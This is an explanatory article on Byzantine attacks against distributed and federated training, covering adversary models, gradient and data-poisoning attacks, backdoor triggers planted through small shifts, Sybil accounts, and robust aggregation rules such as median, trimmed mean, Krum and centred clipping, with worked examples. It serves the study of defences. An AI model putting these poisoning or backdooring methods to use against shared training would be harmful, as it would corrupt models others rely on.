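# Decentralised and federated learning under Byzantine attack: arbitrary messages and adversarial delays

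## How machines train one model together, and how one bad participant can ruin it

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine handles its own share of the data or the computation, and the machines exchange messages to improve the same model. People train this way because a large model would take too long on one computer, or because the data are stored on phones or in hospitals and the owners will not hand the data over. In both cases, the result depends on messages from machines that nobody can fully check. A machine may break, run faulty software or be controlled by someone who wants the training to fail.

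Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may deviate from the protocol in any way, for any reason, and *honest* if it follows the protocol. An honest machine may still be slow or have unusual data, and much of the difficulty in this field arises because such a machine can look just like a hostile one. There are n participants, of which f are Byzantine and h = n − f are honest. Designers often give the system an upper limit on f, but never the identities of the Byzantine machines.

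The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* imagines divisions of the Byzantine army camped around an enemy city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on one plan, but some of them are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". A traitor does the most harm by telling different generals different things. Suppose the commander tells a lieutenant to attack, but a fellow lieutenant reports that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. The paper proves that, when messages carry no unforgeable signature, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

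A Byzantine fault does not have to be malicious. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) includes temporary malfunctions that make a machine behave in unintended ways.

### Gradients and stochastic gradient descent

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which can be written as one vector x. A loss function f(x) measures how badly the model does on the data with those parameters. The gradient ∇f(x) is a vector of the same length, and each entry tells how fast the loss rises as the matching parameter rises. To lower the loss, gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, again and again:

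$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \, \nabla f(x)$$

The number η is the step size.

Suppose a model predicts a number x, which is also its only parameter. Its loss on a data point a is ½(x − a)², so the gradient is x − a. If the data points are 2, 4 and 6 and x = 10, the gradients are 8, 6 and 4. Their average is 6, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves x to 9.4.

Computing that average takes a pass over the whole dataset for every step, which is far too slow with billions of examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead picks one example or a small batch at random and uses only its gradient, which might be 8, 6 or 4, to take a step. Each step is noisy, but the steps are right on average and take very little computation.

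### With a server and without one

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) analyses a setup in which a central server holds the model's parameters and training runs in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to every worker. Each worker draws a sample of data, computes a gradient estimate V and sends it back. The server combines the n estimates into one vector with an aggregation rule, usually the plain average, and uses the result to update the parameters. One reason to use many workers is to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. If the workers' errors are independent, averaging n estimates divides the variance of the noise by n.

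*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging for phones, which cannot all read from the same dataset as workers in a data centre can. The server picks a random fraction of the devices, called clients, and sends them the current model. Each client makes several passes of SGD over its own data, which never leave the device, and returns the resulting parameters. The server then averages these models, weighting each in proportion to its client's number of examples.

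If every client took just one step on all its data, federated averaging would be equivalent to averaging gradients. Clients do extra local work to reduce communication, and in the experiments this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronised SGD. Whether averaging whole neural networks works can depend on their starting parameters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the resulting model performed badly, but when the two networks had started from the same parameters and trained on different data, the averaged model was better than either. Federated averaging relies on this effect by starting all clients from the same model in each round.

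A group of machines can also do without the server. In the method that Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, study, each participant, now called a node, keeps its own copy of the model. At every step node i replaces its copy with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' copies, and subtracts a gradient step computed on its own data:

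$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j - \eta \, g_i$$

Here W<sub>ij</sub> is the weight node i gives to node j, and the weights add up to one. On a ring, a node might give a third each to itself and its two neighbours. Repeated averaging brings the copies closer together. Each node on a ring handles less traffic than a server would, because it exchanges vectors with only two neighbours in every round, however large the ring is, instead of with all n workers. On slow networks, Lian and colleagues measured speeds up to ten times those of well-tuned systems with a server.

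These methods are in use. Google, Apple, and groups of hospitals and banks have built federated systems, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). In Google's newest system, however, phones upload encrypted data, and secure hardware in the data centre computes the gradients. In 2026, two groups trained language models over the internet on hardware that strangers supplied. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained one with 8.6 billion parameters (*Agora*), and Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained one with 72 billion (*Covenant-72B*).

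### One message is enough

Suppose worker n is Byzantine and the adversary behind it wants the server's average to equal some vector U. The average is (V₁ + … + Vₙ)/n. Set that equal to U and solve for the one vector the adversary controls:

$$V_n = nU - (V_1 + \dots + V_{n-1})$$

When the server adds up the vectors, the honest ones cancel and nU remains. It then divides by n and gets U, exactly the outcome the adversary chose.

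Suppose five workers train a model with two parameters, and the four honest workers send (2, −1), (3, 0), (1, −2) and (2, −1). These four vectors sum to (8, −4) and average (2, −1). Worker 5 can then do any of the following.

| Average the adversary wants | Vector worker 5 sends | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−8, 4) | The model stops moving |
| (−2, 1) | (−18, 9) | The model moves in the wrong direction and the loss rises |
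| (100, 100) | (492, 504) | The parameters jump far from anything useful |

Recruiting more honest workers does not help, since with a thousand workers the adversary multiplies U by 1,000 instead of 5. Blanchard and colleagues prove the result for every rule that adds up the vectors with fixed non-zero weights, so unequal weights do not help either. The same algebra applies to federated averaging and to the nodes on a ring, where a Byzantine neighbour can set an honest node's average to any value. Setting the bad worker's weight to zero would work, but the server would have to know which worker that is. McMahan and colleagues knew that clients might send corrupted updates but left the problem outside their paper's scope.

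The formula makes the strong assumption that the adversary sees the honest vectors before sending its own, but the attack hardly depends on it. An adversary who sees nothing can send an enormous vector, and 1/n of it will end up in the average. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, add that averaging a random subset of the vectors also fails, because their adversary knows the server's random choices in advance. Without that knowledge, the adversary would only have to wait until the server picked a worker it controls.

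The takeover is possible because a worker can send a vector of any length. The longest honest vector above has length 3. If the server shrank anything longer to that length, worker 5 could do no more than push directly against the others, and the average would be about (1.06, −0.53), roughly half the honest step. Lidin and colleagues scale contributions by their median length for this reason. Limiting length helps, but two such workers among five would still cancel almost all of the step.

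### When honest machines disagree

Another idea is to discard any vector that looks unusual. How well this works depends on the data. If all honest machines sample from the same distribution (called identical, homogeneous or IID data), their gradients differ only because of random sampling. With large enough samples, the gradients cluster closely around the true gradient, so a vector far from the cluster is suspect.

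On phones, by contrast, each client's data reflects one person's habits, so the data is heterogeneous. McMahan and colleagues allow for clients whose own loss is an arbitrarily bad guide to the loss over everyone's data. Suppose that, in the earlier one-parameter model, four honest clients hold the data points 0, 0, 0 and 10. The best common answer is the mean, 2.5, where the clients' gradients are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and −7.5 and add up to zero. A server that discards the outlier gets an average gradient of 2.5 instead, and keeps stepping until x reaches 0. It has discarded the only evidence for 10, which came from an honest client. A Byzantine client could also have sent −7.5 in that round, so no rule that uses only these four numbers can tell the two cases apart.

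### Training in rounds and training without waiting

A round lasts until its slowest worker finishes. If worker A needs 20 seconds to compute a gradient, B needs 25 and C needs 70, and we ignore the time messages spend in transit, the server makes its first update at second 70, after A has sat idle for 50 seconds and B for 45. Most large-scale training still works this way, as Maranjyan (2026) notes in *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data*, and the wasted time may grow with the number of machines. Google has begun to relax the requirement to wait for every worker, even for its own chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central synchroniser that merges updates once a minimum number of groups of chips have reported, and leaves stragglers out of that merge.

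Asynchronous SGD removes the waiting. The server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives and sends the new model back to that worker alone, which immediately starts computing its next gradient. As a result, gradients go out of date. The *staleness* of a gradient is the number of model updates made between the worker receiving the model and the server applying the gradient, as defined in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2016). Some authors, including Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026), also count the update that applies the gradient, so their figures are one higher.

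The table shows the three workers over 70 seconds. All three are honest and hold the same data point, 4. The model starts at x = 10 as version 0, the step size is 0.3, and each update produces the next version.

| Second | Worker | Version it computed on | Version on arrival | Staleness | x after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.20 |
| 25 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.40 |
| 40 | A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5.14 |
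| 50 | B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4.42 |
| 60 | A | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4.08 |
| 70 | C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.28 |

After a minute the model has almost reached the right answer, while training in rounds would not have moved it at all. Then C's gradient arrives late and moves x well past the target, even though every machine is honest and C computed the gradient correctly for x = 10. A smaller step size would reduce the overshoot but slow the rest of training.

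A Byzantine worker can attack more easily here than in rounds. Its vector is no longer averaged with the others, so an adversary who knows the current x can move the model to any point z in one update by sending (x − z)/η. A Byzantine worker can also send updates more often than the others. Worker A supplied three of the six updates above because it was fast, and a worker that makes up its vectors instead of computing them can answer immediately every time.

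Defences are also harder to build for asynchronous SGD. In a synchronous round, the server can compare n vectors computed on the same model. In asynchronous SGD, the vectors arrive one at a time and are computed on different versions of the model, so even honest workers with identical data send different vectors. Missing messages are harder to interpret too. In Chen and colleagues' method, the server treats a machine that sends nothing in a round as Byzantine, which is sound only if every honest message arrives within a known time.

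## What a Byzantine participant can know and send

Even when every message arrives on time, "may deviate in any way" combines several assumptions, and a defence may depend on only some of them. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) give a full version for training without a server in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, where they call the adversary "omniscient but not omnipotent". It controls all f Byzantine nodes and knows the learning objective, the algorithm, the data and which nodes are honest. Its nodes can send any message, and different messages to different recipients. Separately, the adversary can delay honest nodes' messages, but it cannot alter them or pass off its own messages as theirs.

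### What the adversary may do

A Byzantine worker can send a vector that is not a gradient. The server receives a list of numbers that does not show whether anyone computed it from data.

Collusion matters because many defences treat a vector as reliable if others are close to it. A single false vector usually has no close neighbours, but if three workers send the same false vector, each copy has two neighbours at distance zero, however wrong it is. Machines that break independently would hardly ever send the same false vector, so a defence that copes with random faults can still fail against one adversary that controls several machines.

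A worker normally cannot see what the others send. Researchers still assume an adversary with full knowledge, partly because a guarantee against it also holds against one that knows less. Secrecy also gives limited protection, because if all workers sample from the same distribution, the adversary can estimate the honest average and spread from its own machines' data, as Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) did in *A Little Is Enough*. Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025), in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary*, call an adversary *rushing* if it knows the honest participants' random choices for the current round before it acts. The exact takeover of an average in the previous section needs a rushing adversary.

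Equivocation means sending different messages to different recipients when the protocol requires the same one. A worker that reports only to a single trusted server cannot equivocate, but among peers equivocation can prevent agreement. For example, suppose there are three nodes, where A holds 0, B holds 10 and C is Byzantine. In each round, A and B move to the median of their own number and the two they receive. If C had to send both the same number, A and B would have the same three numbers and would agree after one round. Instead, C sends 0 to A and 10 to B. A has 0, 10 and 0 and stays at 0, while B has 0, 10 and 10 and stays at 10. C can repeat this every round, so A and B never agree, and neither receives a number that looks suspicious.

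A static adversary must choose its f machines before the run, while an adaptive one can choose them during the run. Dufoulon and Pandurangan note that this makes no difference for a deterministic protocol, because the adversary can work out the entire run in advance. It matters when the protocol makes random choices. Suppose the adversary can control 10 of 100 participants, and a server draws three at random to vote on whether an update is acceptable. A static adversary controls two or more of the three in about 2.6% of draws, whereas an adaptive adversary can wait for the draw and then take over two of them.

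*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) goes further and lets the Byzantine set change in every round, limiting only its size. A server therefore cannot rely on a list of past offenders, because a machine that was Byzantine in one round may be honest in the next.

### What the adversary may not do

If the adversary could alter honest messages, it could replace every vector sent to the server, and adding honest participants would be useless. Digital signatures prevent this because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature. An adversary who can tamper with a few connections still fits the model if the workers behind those connections are counted as corrupted, as Baruch and colleagues do.

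The adversary also may not create identities at will. Guarantees in this field depend on counts, such as "fewer than half of the workers". In a Sybil attack, the adversary raises its count by joining under many names, without owning more machines. If 100 honest workers take part and one laptop registers 101 accounts, the adversary controls a majority, and a rule that tolerates only a minority loses its guarantee. Signatures alone do not prevent this, because they show which account sent a message but not whether two accounts have the same owner. El-Mhamdi and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a known list of n nodes whose messages the others can authenticate. A system that anyone may join has to make identities hard to obtain in some other way. Fake identities are easy to create on the open internet. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Equivalence Between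 Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that Facebook removed more than five billion fake accounts in 2019.

Finally, the adversary controls at most f participants. Designers assume this limit and usually cannot enforce it. f must be less than half the number of participants. Suppose half of the participants report data that point to 0 and the other half report data that point to 10. The server receives the same messages whichever half is Byzantine, so it cannot determine which half to follow.

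A defence can also fail when well under half the participants are malicious, if its designer underestimated f. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested Multi-Krum, a rule that averages only the vectors with the closest neighbours, and set it to tolerate 10% malicious gradients. They trained a network to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, while the attack tried to increase the network's loss. The network reached 63.2% accuracy with 5% malicious gradients and 33.7% with 10%, and it did no better than guessing with 20%.

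### Participants that resemble a Byzantine one

| Participant | Follows the protocol? | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | Until it stops | Correct messages, then none |
| Poisoner of training data | Yes, but on false data | The correct gradient of false data |
| Free-rider | No | Something cheap, such as an old or copied update |
| Curious observer | Yes | Correct updates |
| Byzantine | Not necessarily | Anything, including all of the above |

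A participant that can only crash never sends false messages, so the others can trust every message they receive from it. They have to compare messages to guard against a Byzantine participant, and this comparison requires more honest participants.

A free-rider wants the finished model, or a payment, without doing the work, and can do harm without meaning to. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on federated learning (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes a deliberate version called the mimic attack, in which every Byzantine client copies the update of one honest client. The copies are hard to filter out because they are identical to an honest update, and they give that client's data more weight and everyone else's less.

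A curious observer counts as honest here because it follows the protocol, but it tries to learn other people's data from their updates. Bouaziz and colleagues describe one method, gradient inversion, in which the observer searches for data points whose gradient matches the one it has seen. Rules that filter bad updates do not prevent this, because the observer sends no bad updates.

### False data and false gradients

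Unlike a Byzantine worker, a data poisoner can send only vectors that are the gradient of some data, but in a simple model this hardly restricts it. In the earlier one-parameter model, a data point a gives the gradient x − a. Suppose four honest workers each hold the data point 4, and the adversary wants the model to settle at 10. At x = 10 each honest gradient is 6, so a Byzantine worker can hold the model there by sending −24. A poisoner can do the same by reporting the data point 34, since its gradient at x = 10 is −24 and the mean of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 34 is 10. The restriction matters more if the server can check the data. If valid data points lie between 0 and 10, the poisoner can move the result no further than 5.2, while the Byzantine worker can still send −24.

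Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a general version for personalised federated learning, in which each user keeps a personal model θₙ alongside a shared model ρ. The system minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \sum_n R(\rho, \theta_n)$$

The first sum measures how badly each personal model fits its user's data Dₙ, and the second penalises personal models for differing from the shared model ρ. The theorem states that an attacker who sends false gradients can bring ρ to a chosen target if and only if, for every tolerance ε, some false dataset would bring ρ within ε of that target.

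The proof uses an intermediate attack in which the attacker reports a fixed false personal model. If the false gradients converge, some false model produces approximately their limit. If the attacker then labels enough data according to this model, the system will learn the model from the data and reach nearly the same result as it would under the false gradients.

These steps require convex losses, which roughly means losses with a single valley, and a constant step size. The false gradients must converge, which excludes an attacker who keeps changing direction. The system must also be able to recover any user's preferred model if that user supplies enough data. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this property local PAC* learning and prove it for linear and logistic regression. Deep neural networks generally fail the condition used in their proof, partly because swapping two neurons changes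 the parameters but not the function, so the preferred model is not well defined. For such networks, the theory covers only an attack on the last layer, with the other layers frozen.

A small dataset was enough for the attack in the experiment, although the theorem does not guarantee this. Ten honest users together held 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and an attacker with 2,000 invented images taught the shared model to read every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on. Some of the invented images had pixel values outside the valid range, and a version of the attack with only valid pixels needed many more images. The attack also depended on a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, which lets one user pull the shared model arbitrarily hard. The false-gradient version of the attack failed when the penalty was replaced with the plain distance, which caps each user's pull.

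For whole neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Bouaziz and colleagues computed a malicious gradient at every step, then searched for images whose gradients came close to it. Every poisoned input was a validly encoded image, and with poison making up only 1% of each batch, three of four runs diverged under plain SGD. Sending the malicious gradients directly did more damage. Against Adam, a common variant of SGD that rescales its steps, direct gradient attacks reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing, while poisoned images only slowed training and lowered the best accuracy by a few points. The attacker also knew the current parameters at every step, which someone who only uploads photographs usually does not.

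### Why the dangerous messages look ordinary

Enormous vectors ruin a plain average, but a server can easily shorten or discard them. A careful adversary therefore stays within the range that honest vectors already cover. That range can be wide, because each worker draws its own sample. Near an optimum the true gradient shrinks towards zero, but the sampling noise does not. Suppose that in one coordinate the honest values average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. About one honest worker in seven then sends a value below −1, so −1 does not stand out. But if the server adopts −1, the parameter moves in the wrong direction, and ten times as far as it should.

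Baruch and colleagues worked out how far colluding workers can shift a value before a rule based on the median discards it. The median is the middle value once the server has sorted all n. The f Byzantine workers all send the same value, so to form a majority they need only s honest workers who happen to lie beyond it:

$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - f$$

They assume that the honest values are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and choose the largest z for which

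$$\phi(z) < \frac{n - s}{n}$$

Here φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below μ + zσ. Each Byzantine worker then sends μ + zσ in every coordinate.

For 50 workers of which 24 are Byzantine, s = 26 − 24 = 2. The right-hand side is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75. If two honest workers lie above μ + 1.75σ, the sorted list has 24 honest values first, then the 24 Byzantine ones, then the last two honest ones. The two middle positions, 25 and 26, therefore both hold Byzantine values.

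The figure of 1.75 is too optimistic for the adversary, however. Only 26 of the 50 workers are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one worker, not two. Zhang and colleagues give a bound that divides by the number of honest workers:

$$\phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \rfloor}{n - f} = \frac{24}{26} \approx 0.923$$

This gives z ≈ 1.43. With normally distributed values, the chance that at least two honest workers lie beyond the Byzantine value in a given coordinate is about 60% at z = 1.43 and 28% at z = 1.75. Overshooting weakens the attack on a plain median only slightly, because if no honest worker lies beyond the Byzantine value, the two middle values in the list are the two highest honest ones, which are well above μ.

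Distances between whole vectors do not expose the attack either. If all d coordinates have the same spread, the squared distance averages 2dσ² between two honest vectors and (1 + z²)dσ² between an honest vector and a Byzantine one. These are equal at z = 1. The Byzantine vectors are also identical to one another, which makes Krum, a rule that selects the single vector with the closest neighbours, more likely to select one of them.

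Baruch and colleagues tested a shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the workers corrupted. Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. It fell by about two-thirds with Krum and by 45% with a trimmed mean, which averages only values near the median. With plain averaging, which has no defence, it fell by only 28%, because averaging dilutes a small shift. The adversary can also prepare for plain averaging by having one corrupted worker send an enormous vector while the others send the slightly shifted one.

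Small shifts can also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give the adversary's chosen answer. Baruch and colleagues tested this with 24% of workers corrupted. A bright square in the corner of an image produced the adversary's label more than 80% of the time under all three robust rules they tried. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only to between 51.9% and 55.6%, a drop that someone training a model for a new task might not notice without an earlier result for comparison.

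### Turning the step around

Xie and colleagues looked at direction instead of distance. If the server takes a small step along an aggregated vector v, the loss changes as follows:

$$f(x - \eta v) \approx f(x) - \eta \, \langle \nabla f(x), v \rangle$$

The loss falls only if the inner product ⟨∇f(x), v⟩ is positive, which means that v points less than 90 degrees away from the gradient. Earlier theorems had mostly bounded the distance between v and the true gradient. If that distance is at most 1 and the gradient has length 5, v must point in roughly the same direction as the gradient. If the gradient has shrunk to length 0.5, v can point in the opposite direction and still satisfy the bound.

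Their attack, inner-product manipulation, makes every Byzantine worker send −ε times the honest average, for some positive ε. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both this attack and the previous one as ḡ + ζa, where ḡ estimates the true gradient and ζ scales the attack vector a. In "A Little Is Enough", a is minus the standard deviation in each coordinate, so the adversary shifts each coordinate of the average by a multiple of its standard deviation. In inner-product manipulation, a is −ḡ, so the adversary sends (1 − ζ)ḡ, which points opposite to ḡ when ζ is greater than 1.

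The right ε depends on the rule. Against a median, the false values only need the opposite sign to the honest average. If three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their average is 0.1, but two Byzantine values of −4 and −2 make the median −0.1. Against Krum, small values work best. Xie and colleagues give an example with six honest values of 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5 and three Byzantine values of −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because the Byzantine values are close to one another and to the lowest honest ones, although the honest average is about 0.22.

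In a CIFAR-10 test with 25 workers, 11 Byzantine workers sent the reversed gradient scaled by ε. Krum failed when ε was small and even when it was 1, but withstood the attack when ε was large. Blanchard and colleagues, who introduced Krum, had not found this weakness because their strongest attacker greatly enlarged the reversed gradient. With ε = 0.1, the 11 workers in the CIFAR-10 test would only have cut a plain average to about half the honest step.

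The earlier theorems are consistent with these results, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Krum's guarantee requires the true gradient to be large compared with the noise, which stops being the case as training approaches an optimum. For the median, they prove that with 12 of 25 workers Byzantine, a successful attack exists once the true gradient in every coordinate is below about 0.29 standard deviations. According to the NeurIPS (2019) meta-review of "A Little Is Enough", some of the defeated methods may likewise still be robust in the setting they were designed for.

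Both attacks are now standard tests. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) include them in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing defences, along with versions that tune the size of the shift to do the most damage. Doing well against one attack is weak evidence that a defence will do well against others. In their example, a trimmed mean with two extra layers of protection did well against the tuned version of "A Little Is Enough" and badly against two other attacks.

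### How realistic is this adversary?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that federated learning in production faces much weaker adversaries than attack papers assume. Those papers typically assume 50 to 100 clients, with 20% to 50% of them compromised. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an adversary with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% of clients a practical upper limit for an adversary who sends false updates, because it has to break into each device, and 0.1% for one who only poisons data. In their model, a data poisoner also cannot see the current parameters, so it has to prepare its data once, before training starts.

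Much of their case is economic. An adversary would have to buy phones at about $25 each or rent a network of hacked ones, avoid detection, and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Controlling 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million in devices alone. Someone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud. An insider who could corrupt a tenth of all clients could probably also corrupt the server, which most defences assume to be honest. Banks or hospitals that train together are bound by contracts, and professionals maintain their software.

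They also ran attacks at these rates against plain averaging:

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Even with 1% of clients compromised, existing robust rules kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most settings. Capping the length of each update protected about as well as the sophisticated rules.

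Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is "highly robust", and that this contradicts the claim that one compromised client can stop it from converging. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because a compromised client can still control the average in any round it takes part in if the server does not limit its update. Such rounds are rare in their setting. If the server samples 50 clients and 0.01% are compromised, about one round in 200 includes a compromised client. Even so, accuracy fell by 10 points on FEMNIST, 9 on Purchase and nearly 4 on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere they describe a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service and hard to detect. By that standard, plain averaging failed against false updates on all three datasets. The case for averaging with a cap on the length of each update is much stronger.

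Farhadkhani and colleagues replied that false gradients are a realistic threat if ordinary users can achieve the same effect with false data. This is a stronger reply to the claim that realistic attackers are weak than to the claim that they are few, because their poisoner was one of 11 users, a far larger share than 0.1%. An attacker would need many fake accounts to reach such a share among millions of users, and Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already prevented those. That assumption may be reasonable for phones with secure hardware, but it is much less reasonable for a recommendation system that learns from what accounts click on and share.

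Newer results from Bouaziz and colleagues weaken another part of the objection, the claim that data poisoning can do only limited damage to neural networks. But their 1% rate is still ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues allow, and their attacker adapts its data to the current parameters. Shejwalkar and colleagues excluded data poisoning by such an attacker, arguing that anyone with that much access to a device would send false updates instead. That argument does not apply to a system that publishes its parameters during training but lets outsiders submit only data.

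The objection is weakest where strangers supply the hardware, as in the two language-model runs of 2026 described earlier. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered institutions under contract and very large numbers of phones, and these runs involve neither. A participant needs model parameters to compute an update, so an attacker who joins the run gets them without breaking into anything. Controlling a given share of the run then costs roughly as much as renting that share of the machines, or less if the organisers cannot detect that one owner holds many accounts.

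## Robust aggregation when every honest message arrives on time

A server that receives all n updates before each step can replace the average with a rule that a minority cannot control. Researchers now know fairly precisely how well such rules can perform in a synchronous network, where every honest message arrives within a known time.

### What makes a rule robust

A robust rule gets close to the average of the honest updates without knowing which ones they are. Let F be the rule and x̄<sub>S</sub> the average of the updates in a set S. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and every set S of n − f of them,

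$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2$$

The inequality must hold for every S because any n − f of the workers might be the honest ones. In it, κ multiplies the honest spread, which is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average. If f stays clearly below n/2, the best rules have a κ of at most a constant times the Byzantine fraction f/n, so their squared error is at most a constant times the Byzantine fraction times the honest spread.

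No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose f workers send 1 and the other n − f send 0. If the workers that sent 0 are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so F must return exactly 0. But the honest workers may instead be the f that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0. Then the honest average is f/(n − f), the squared error of returning 0 is f²/(n − f)², and the spread is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the error by the spread gives f/(n − 2f). For 100 workers, this lower bound is 0.125 with 10 Byzantine workers, 2 with 40 and 24.5 with 49. It grows without limit as f approaches n/2, where, as shown earlier, the server cannot tell which half to follow.

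### Five rules and seven updates

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all n vectors. A plain average minimises the total squared distance instead, so distant vectors affect it much more. Krum returns the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.

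Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, added centred clipping. The server starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's result, and moves it by the average of the shortened differences:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n}$$

Here c<sub>i</sub> is the difference x<sub>i</sub> − v, which the server shortens to length τ if it is longer than that. No worker can move v by more than τ/n, whatever it sends. But the server has to choose τ, and the right choice depends on the spread of the honest messages, which the server does not know.

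Suppose five honest workers send (−1, 1), (1, −1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 0). Their average is (2, 1) and their spread is 6. Two Byzantine workers both send (−1, −1), which is only slightly farther from the honest average than the farthest honest update. The table also shows what happens if they both send (−100, −100) instead.

| Rule | Result if both send (−100, −100) | Result if both send (−1, −1) | Squared error in the second case |
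|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−27.1, −27.9) | (1.14, 0.43) | 1.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2.0 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.67, 0) | (0.67, 0) | 2.8 |
| Geometric median | (0.85, −0.38) | (0.62, 0.05) | 2.8 |
| Krum | (3, 2) | (−1, −1) | 13 |

The median and the trimmed mean give the same results in both cases, because they use only the order of the extreme values, not their size. Krum does well against the crude attack but badly against the discreet one. The n − f − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours of each Byzantine vector are the other Byzantine vector, at distance 0, and two honest vectors, each at squared distance 4, which gives a score of 8. No honest vector scores below 16. The server therefore adopts (−1, −1), which points away from the honest average, and the loss rises.

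An error of 2.2 times the spread is consistent with Krum's guarantee. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists a bound on Krum's κ that is never below 6. The bounds for the two medians also do not shrink as f/n shrinks. Among these four robust rules, only the trimmed mean has a κ of the best possible order on its own.

### Why one round is not enough

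Some of these rules perform poorly even when every worker is honest. If the honest values are skewed, their median differs from their mean, and adding workers does not remove the difference. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 16 honest workers on identically distributed but unbalanced data, with half of the images showing one digit, a quarter another, and so on. Each worker used one image per step, so most gradients in any round came from the two most common digits. Training with the coordinate-wise or the geometric median reached only about 75% accuracy, which is the share of those two digits in the data. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

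Attackers can exploit the noise further by pushing in the same direction in every round. If the loss is (μ/2)(x − 4)², with curvature μ, its gradient is μ(x − 4). When Byzantine workers shift the aggregate by b in every round, the steps stop where the gradient cancels the shift, at a distance b/μ from the minimum at x = 4. The excess loss there is b²/(2μ), an error floor that more rounds do not reduce.

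Karimireddy and colleagues proved that such a floor exists for every method that ignores who sent which message, meaning that its result stays the same when the workers' names are reshuffled in every round. For any such method, there is a problem on which the expected excess loss stays above a constant times δσ²/μ, where δ is the Byzantine fraction and σ² is the variance of an honest worker's gradient noise. The floor therefore grows without limit as μ shrinks and the loss becomes flatter. All the rules in the table above have this weakness if the server applies them to each round's gradients separately.

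Suppose a tenth of the updates in every round are unusually low. If the cause is skewed honest noise, different workers send the low values each time, and those values belong in the average. If the cause is an attack, the low values come from the same Byzantine workers every round. The server can distinguish these cases only if it tracks which worker sent each update, because the values are the same in both.

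Worker momentum uses this difference. Each honest worker i sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_i \leftarrow \beta\, m_i + (1-\beta)\, g_i$$

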